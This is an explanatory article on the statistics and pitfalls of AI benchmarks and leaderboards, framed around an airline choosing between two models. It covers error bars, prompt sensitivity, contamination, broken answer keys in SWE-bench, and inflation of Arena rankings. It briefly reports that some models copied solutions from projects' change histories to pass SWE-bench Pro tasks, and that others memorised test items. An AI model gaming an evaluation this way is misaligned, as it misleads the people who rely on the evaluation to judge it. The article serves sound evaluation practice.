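Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. Miller compared the two formulas on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered formula gave an error of 1.34 points and the simple formula gave 0.44, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The correction was smaller on tests with fewer questions per group. It nearly doubled the error on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and added only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

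Another source of noise is the model itself. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a different label on a second run. If the staff run each message *K* times and average the results, the squared standard error becomes

SE² = (*V*(items) + *V*(runs) / *K*) / *n*

where *V*(items) is the variance in how hard the items are for the model and *V*(runs) the average variance between runs on one item. Repeating runs shrinks only the second part. In one of Miller's invented cases, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. No number of runs would bring it below about 6.6. The staff should average the runs for each message first and then apply the formula to those averages. Treating 1,000 messages run ten times as 10,000 observations would make the result look far more precise than it is.

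Some testers lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to get the same answer each time. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, because it changes the model being tested. A question the model would get right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right. The variation between runs then becomes extra variation between questions, which rerunning the test cannot remove.

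Whether more runs are enough depends on what the score is for. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the specific questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If only the benchmark's questions matter, their selection adds no uncertainty, and repeated runs can make the estimate as precise as needed. An estimate of generalised accuracy includes the uncertainty from selecting questions, so its interval is wider, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The airline needs generalised accuracy because it cares about next month's messages.

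### When the test is small

The 1.96 in these intervals relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few results, the curve fits badly. If a model passes all 20 cases in a small test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with known true accuracy. With 100 independent items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results to estimate their spread, didn't fix this. The Wilson interval, a century-old formula included in standard statistical software, did. So did a Bayesian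 calculation that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results. For 20 passes out of 20, both methods put the lower limit at about 84%.

For small tests with clustered items or paired models, only Bayesian methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The simulations favoured these methods somewhat, because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the methods assume. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those based on a bell curve.

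The choice hardly matters for the airline's first 200 messages, because the Wilson interval for model A, 83.9% to 92.6%, is less than a point away from the earlier one at either end. It matters more for two very accurate models, because a paired comparison depends on the number of items on which they disagree. If they disagree on only 11 of 1,000 items, the test is effectively a small one.

### Items that tell models apart

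Counting items treats them all alike, though some reveal far more than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates how much each item contributes. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A computer estimates all three from a table showing which models got which items right.

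If two models have abilities 1 and 0, the stronger has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, and the weaker has a 27% chance. If the item's difficulty were −4 instead, both would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, so the result would barely help show which model is better. A benchmark on which every model scores 98% consists mostly of such easy items, so it needs a large number of them to tell the models apart.

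Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, applied this approach to language-model leaderboards, using results from SQuAD. They proposed ranking models by estimated ability and using the item estimates to choose which questions to inspect. An item with negative discrimination, which stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones, may have the wrong answer in the key.

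NIST applied a closely related method, the generalised linear mixed model, to 22 models on three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, the method gave much the same accuracies as plain averaging, with narrower intervals. Unlike averaging, it also showed that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different things are hard for people and models, or the labels were poor.

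The gain requires stronger assumptions. The simple formula describes each model's ability with a single number, and the evidence is mixed on whether that is enough for language models. Estimating an item's difficulty also requires results from many models. The airline has only two, so it is better off using the paired comparison for its own messages.

### When the wording of the prompt changes the order

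None of these intervals accounts for the choice of prompt, the text containing the model's instructions and the test item. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only formatting details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a heading like "Passage". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst format was typically 7.5 points and reached 76 in one extreme case.

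Changing the prompt format also changed the order of the models. The researchers compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. When one led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under another. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A significance test assumes a fixed prompt, so a lead can be significant even if it exists only under that prompt.

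Rankings on multiple-choice tests can also depend on arbitrary details of format and scoring. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ranked 11 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and then varied such details. Replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols, always putting the right answer in the same position, or changing how the software determines the model's choice moved some models by up to eight places. Every model they tested favoured certain positions or symbols, some much more than others, so each change helped some models and hurt others. Shuffling the answers also changed the ranking, though that experiment used only three subjects, and some of the movement may have been sampling noise.

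Those models are now old, and some of the effect came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. Conventional scoring compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options, or looked for an exact form of words. With this scoring, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template. Most of that variation disappeared when a model grader judged whether the answer was right in substance. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that they rank the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

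Hua and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. On GPQA-Diamond, the rank correlation for those four models reached only 0.50 even with the model grader. When people checked a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, 27% of questions had answers that were right under some templates and wrong under others.

Newer models are still sensitive to untidy input. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray quotation marks, extra spaces and rewordings to standard benchmarks. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Rewording the question lowered Opus's score by only 0.4. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models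 (models whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap, including one between two nearly tied models, and each test ran only once, so some swaps would have happened without the changes. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks disrupted the ranking far more than splitting words did.

When a model grades the answers, the wording of the grader's prompt can also change the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which one grader scored four models' answers to SQuAD questions under five wordings of its instructions. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.18, and two different models took first place depending on the wording. With only four models, one swap in the ranking changes the correlation a lot, but even a buyer who only wanted to know the winner could have been misled.

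Developers can also benefit from choosing the prompt without meaning to cheat. One leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, lets developers supply their own prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows that giving one model its best prompt while the others keep the default is enough to change its rank noticeably.

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible prompt formats instead of a single score. That suits a researcher who wants to describe a model in general. The airline will use only one prompt, so it can look for a good one for each model on a separate batch of messages, then compare the models on the 1,000 test messages without changing the prompts again. If the staff tried ten prompts on the test messages and kept the best score, part of that score would be luck. They should also leave the customers'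 typos in, since next month's messages will have them too.

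## Judging a score on a public test set

The suppliers of models A and B will also quote scores on public test sets. Such a score can mislead for five reasons, even when its margin of error is small. Each reason has different signs, so each needs a separate check.

| Problem | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The score falls on new items of the same kind and difficulty | Write a parallel test, use items newer than the training data, or reword old items |
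| Overfitting through reuse | Later models gain on the old items but much less on new ones | Run models of many different ages on a new test set |
| Training for the test's task | A model does well in one format and badly in another | Change the format, or give all models the same extra training |
| Faulty answer key | Strong models fail the same items, with answers that look right | Have experts re-audit the items |
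| Saturation | The leading scores bunch together near the maximum | Compare the gaps with the standard error, and add harder items |

### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. Some developers search for copies first. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search covers only the data the developer includes, and a buyer who can't see the training data can't repeat it.

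An outsider can write a parallel test instead. Suppose model A scores 94% and model B 90% on 1,000 public customer-service messages, but they score 86% and 88% on 1,000 new messages that the airline's staff wrote to the same specification. B's score may have fallen only because the new messages are slightly harder. A's fell by six points more, which is too much to put down to chance, so A had probably seen some of the public messages or close copies of them.

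Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran this check on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They had people write a parallel set, GSM1k, without help from language models, and kept 1,205 problems. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, then tested whether the two sets were comparable. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two older models that could not have seen GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

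The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on them, while the scores of the leading models of the day hardly fell. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's test items tended to lose more points (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised those items. But the affected models had not merely memorised answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

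The leading models may have avoided the drop because their developers removed test items from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems without having been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family to show no drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model with a stable score may still have been trained on the test, because it could have solved the problems without remembering the answers.

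Other checks take less work. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their publication dates, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. This works only if the developer discloses that end date, and newer problems may be harder or easier than old ones. Rewording a test item can expose a model that has memorized the exact text, but a model that has memorized the solution may answer both versions correctly.

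Researchers with access to the training data can also compare a model's scores on test items that resemble that data with its scores on items that don't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the items most and least similar to the training data. Some of that difference may arise because problems that appear often on the web are probably also easier.

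### Using one test set again and again

A developer can overfit to a test set without training on any of it. Suppose a supplier tries 20 versions of a model on the same 1,000 messages and advertises the best score. If all 20 are truly 80% accurate, and their errors overlap about as much as A's and B's did, the best version will score about 81.4% on average, because the supplier has picked the luckiest one. When thousands of researchers use the same test set for a decade, the effect could be much larger.

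Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for it in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. They divided any fall in a model's score into three parts:

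old score − new score = adaptation to the old items + change in difficulty + chance

Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 2,000 and 10,000 new images, these drops are too large to be due to chance. The better and generally newer models lost less. This suggests that adaptation to the old test sets was not the main cause, because the newest models came out of the most rounds of tuning and would otherwise have lost the most. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed.

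The remaining explanation was difficulty. The researchers had asked crowdworkers to select the images that showed a given object, and they could vary how often workers had to select an image before it entered the test set. When they matched the original selection rate as closely as they could, accuracy on ImageNet was 12 points below the old level. When they used only the images that workers selected most often, accuracy was 2 points above the old level. The choice of images therefore moved scores by 14 points, even though all the images had correct labels and came from the same pool.

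A lower score on a new test set is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the testers have also checked that the new items are no harder, as Zhang and colleagues did. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reusing the original test set had inflated every model's score on it by a similar number of points, but they did rule out the more worrying possibility that years of apparent progress applied only to those particular photographs.

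One explanation they consider comes from the Ladder, an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt for running competitions. The Ladder gives a competitor a new score only if the entry clearly beats their previous best, so competitors can't use small, lucky gains to tune their entries. Researchers may have unintentionally done something similar by paying attention only to clear improvements.

### Training for the kind of test

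Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test without including any test items. They might add thousands of multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam, or choose the mix of training text that raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't regard it as cheating, but they show that it can make one model look better than another, and few buyers would guess that this was the reason.

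Researchers divided 56 openly available models into those trained before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the newer ones led by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and by 19 on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap fell to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

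Two further experiments support their explanation. When the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K over the rest, similar to the newer generation's lead. The second experiment used ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both normally score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer, without showing it the options as a list. Newer models had no lead in that format, but a large lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Leaked answers would probably have helped in either format, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests.

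Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the finding doesn't mean that newer models in general have learned only how to take tests. But a buyer should ask whether the training that raised a score would also help with the buyer's own work. If a supplier trained model A on a million real customer messages, that would help the airline, but practice at choosing between options A to D would be of little use. A buyer usually can't give two commercial models identical extra training, but the airline can test both the way it will use them, by giving them free-text messages and having them name a desk.

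### Faulty answer keys and SWE-bench Verified

Answer keys contain mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. If 5% of a key is wrong, the errors can explain only a small share of the marks lost by a model that scores 60%, but they may explain all the marks lost by a model that scores 95%. SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of programming ability for two years, had this problem even after careful checking.

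The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, together with the code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. The model writes a fix, and software grades it by running hidden tests. The project's developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so they can reject a different fix that works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks and remove the bad ones. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers thought that 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid fix, and that 38.3% had descriptions too vague to be fair. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of these, against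 16% of the original benchmark. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the projects were public.

Developers came to report SWE-bench Verified scores regularly when they launched models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

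In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow. One bug report asked for a diagram tool to read the type hints in a program. The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the report never mentioned, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three at once, and their tests checked all three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

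The auditors deliberately chose tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. They found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the 500. The best model was failing only about 95 tasks, so even if it passed some of the faulty ones, the benchmark had little room left to show real improvement.

The audit also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting was introduced around version 4.1. A model without prior knowledge would have been unlikely to guess the name, so a correct answer to an unfair task can be a warning of contamination.

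OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task and find out what they had memorised. For each task, GPT-5 had the solution and up to 15 turns with each model. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini produced the description and the fix almost word for word from little more than a task's identifying code.

These probes show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for each task, so outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. It is therefore hard to verify OpenAI's claim that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, although the faulty tasks alone were a good reason to stop using it for the strongest models. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the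 score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI still has a page for *SWE-bench Verified*, labelled "Flawed".

### The replacement

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, less than five months after making it. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

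A model that solved 80.3% of the tasks failed only 144, so even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, so faults in the key can raise a score as well as lower it. The model may have passed others by remembering or copying solutions. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

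When the airline checks its own labels, it can start with the 140 messages that both models got wrong, especially those that both sent to the same desk, because those labels may be wrong. But the staff should also reread a random sample of the messages the models got right, because correcting labels only where a model was marked wrong can raise the scores but never lower them.

### When the hard questions run out

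Saturation can affect even measures with no maximum score. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The scale has no upper limit, but the estimate requires tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete.

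METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the exact figure literally. METR had too few long tasks, and it often had to guess how long a person would need for them because it had not timed anyone.

METR then added harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development. The rest of the title says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks take more expert time to prepare, and some important work has no answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable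 Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A measure based only on checkable tasks would have missed both weaknesses.

An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that the trend is more reliable than METR's individual estimates. It allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

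### Why rankings can outlast scores

Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt, who helped to devise the Ladder and to study training on the test task, has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He defends them by arguing that rankings are more reliable than scores. Researchers who want to improve their methods mostly need to know which of two methods is better, so a benchmark can be useful for years even if its percentages are wrong, provided it ranks the methods correctly. His best evidence is the ImageNet replication, in which scores fell by more than ten points but the order stayed almost the same.

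Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Give each classifier a skill *s*, and let the difficulty of the images follow a bell curve with average *μ* and spread *σ*. Then

accuracy = Φ( (*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1) )

where Φ turns its input into a share between 0 and 1 and always rises as the input rises. Take two classifiers with skills of 2 and 1, and let *σ* be 1. If the average difficulty is 0, they score 92% and 76%. If it rises to 0.5, they score 86% and 64%. Both scores fall, the weaker classifier's by more, and the order stays the same. The researchers present this as a plausible account and don't claim that it is the true one.

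The defence depends on the model's assumption that each classifier has a single skill that applies equally to the old and new images. This was a reasonable simplification for ImageNet, because most of the classifiers had learned from the same training photographs. But developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret. A language model trained on the test items, or trained more than others on the test's format, gains an advantage on that benchmark that may disappear elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some families of models looked clearly superior until all the models had received the same extra training. Hardt's own research established this limit on his defence, and he proposes equal training as the remedy.

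A second limit is that rankings are least reliable when the gaps between scores are small. Even on ImageNet, the classifier that ranked fourth on the original test came first on the new images, and the original leader came third. Only 0.4 points had separated the two on the original test. A buyer choosing between two leading models is usually looking at a gap of about that size.

The defence is also of little help to a buyer who needs to know how good a model is, as well as which is better. If the airline can tolerate misdirecting at most 15% of its messages, it can't decide whether to use either model just from a benchmark that correctly ranks B ahead of A. It needs a reliable score, measured on messages like its own against an answer key its staff have checked.

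## Judging a rank based on human votes

An answer key is little help for a question with many good answers, such as how to word an apology for a lost suitcase. Leaderboards based on human votes, such as Arena, don't use one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, which was called LMArena until January 2026. Suppose the supplier of model B advertises an Arena score of 1,420, while model A has 1,400. The airline needs to know what a 20-point lead means before giving it any weight.

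### From votes to scores

A visitor to the site types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena counts only votes cast while the models are still anonymous.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each competitor *i* a positive strength π, and assumes that

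P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 2 in 60% of votes. Arena reports strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where the score *R* is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. In terms of scores, the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

With a 20-point lead, B would be expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or 52.9%, of votes, leaving ties aside. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64% of votes, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

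A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models' scores can be compared even if voters never compared the models directly, provided the models have opponents in common. If X beats Y in 60% of votes and Y beats Z in 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 to 1 that X beats Z, or 69% of votes. This calculation works only if one number describes a model's strength against every opponent and on every kind of prompt.

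The scores also have a margin of error. Between evenly matched models, one point on the scale corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of the vote. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. If the opponents' scores are already well known, 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 11 points. With only that many votes each, B's lead over A would be 20 points, plus or minus about 30. By the formula for planning a comparison, an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 20 points would require about 2,400 direct votes between the two models.

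A few votes can decide a close race. If A won 503 of 1,000 direct votes against B, removing seven of A's wins would put B ahead. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing far fewer than one vote in a thousand from Chatbot Arena data could change which model came first. The researchers looked for the most influential votes, so losing the same number at random would rarely matter. Still, the result is a good reason to treat top models with nearly equal scores as tied, and it shows why someone might bother to cast a small number of dishonest votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the company has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

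### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers can enter unreleased models in Arena under code names. A developer might enter several variants of a new model and release only the one that scores highest. The published score would be inflated even if the variants were equally good, as it was for the supplier that advertised the best of 20 versions on one test set.

Suppose a developer enters 27 variants, each with a true score of 1,400 and a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be

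1,400 + 10 × *E*(27)

where *E*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. *E*(27) is almost exactly 2, so the best variant will score about 1,420. B's whole advantage over A could have arisen in this way.

| Equally good variants | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
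| 50 | 22 points |

The first few variants add the most to the excess. The excess shrinks as the chosen model collects new votes, because those votes had no part in its selection. If the 20-point excess came from 1,200 votes before release and Arena then adds 2,000 new ones, the expected excess falls to 20 × 1,200 / 3,200, or 7.5 points. If Arena used only the new votes, the expected excess would be zero.

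In practice, variants differ, so a developer who tests many may find one that voters really do prefer, and new votes will not remove that advantage. Whether the chosen variant is also better for the airline depends on why voters liked it.

This became a public controversy in April 2025 with Meta's Llama 4. Llama 4 Maverick did very well on the leaderboard, but Meta had entered a different version from the one it released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten their rules.

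### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena covering 2 million battles (votes between two models) and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the data came from public records. To find private variants, the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025.

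The 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* had a stake in the result. Eight of them worked for Cohere, which develops language models and enters them in the Arena. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors' models. They disclose all this in the paper. Their stake doesn't make their counts wrong, but it is a reason to read the counts alongside LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which disputes many of them.

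*The Leaderboard Illusion* is best known for reporting that Meta had 27 private variants in the Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. The paper's conference abstract does not name Meta but adds that the model it then released took second place. LMArena did not dispute the 27. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies enter more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The option was therefore open to everyone in principle, though a small laboratory might not have known that it could enter dozens of variants at once.

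The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a spread of about 65 points between them, several times what voting noise would produce. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points in that case if the variants are equally good, so LMArena's figure is plausible, but it covers only the gain from luck. LMArena regards any further gain as a real improvement, and says a good benchmark should help developers find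 their best model.

The researchers also tried private testing themselves, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and it was right that the gap is ordinary noise, since identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, a gap that luck alone would seldom produce.

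Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that the organisers' first replies avoided this issue. The organisers had said they published a score only for the model a developer released, which doesn't help if the developer chose which model to release by its score. He wanted a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested, and their scores.

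### Data shares and the training experiment

A developer that runs its model on its own servers also learns what Arena's users ask, because it sees every prompt the Arena sends to the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles, whereas no model from Reka, a small company, ever exceeded 3.3%.

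LMArena called the paper's figures for open models misleading and put their true share at 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The figure LMArena disputed, just under 9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. That explains some of the imbalance, but the top developers still received more data.

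Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model to find out how useful such data could be. They held the amount of training constant and varied the share from Arena battles. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o chose the better answer to each prompt.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
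|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the gain was specific to the Arena. LMArena replied that the experiment involved no human votes, so it could not support a claim about Chatbot Arena. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings had closely matched Arena's (a correlation of 98.6%), but rankings that match for ordinary models may not match for models trained on the same kind of prompt. MMLU is also a poor check on whether the training helped elsewhere, because learning to write better replies to open questions may not raise a multiple-choice score. A test on conversations from another source would have been more informative.

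The experiment still makes it plausible that Arena data helps developers climb the ranking. Visitors repeat their own and each other's prompts, so a model can memorise some questions in advance, which the use of new prompts is supposed to prevent. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### Models that disappear

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the organisers' public code listed only 47 as retired. They call these removals silent because the developers received no notice. The removals affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

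Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain. The Bradley-Terry method combines old and new votes as though the mix of prompts stayed the same, but it changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A removed model that was good at Russian could not benefit from this increase, and its old results would still affect the scores of the models it had been compared with.

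The researchers illustrated the problem with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. One model usually lost to another on the first task but beat it on the second. They simulated 1,000 battles mostly on the first task, then 1,000 that shifted towards the second. Retiring that model halfway through changed the rank of all four. This shows that removing models can reorder a ranking, but the researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation doesn't show how much removals had changed the real leaderboard.

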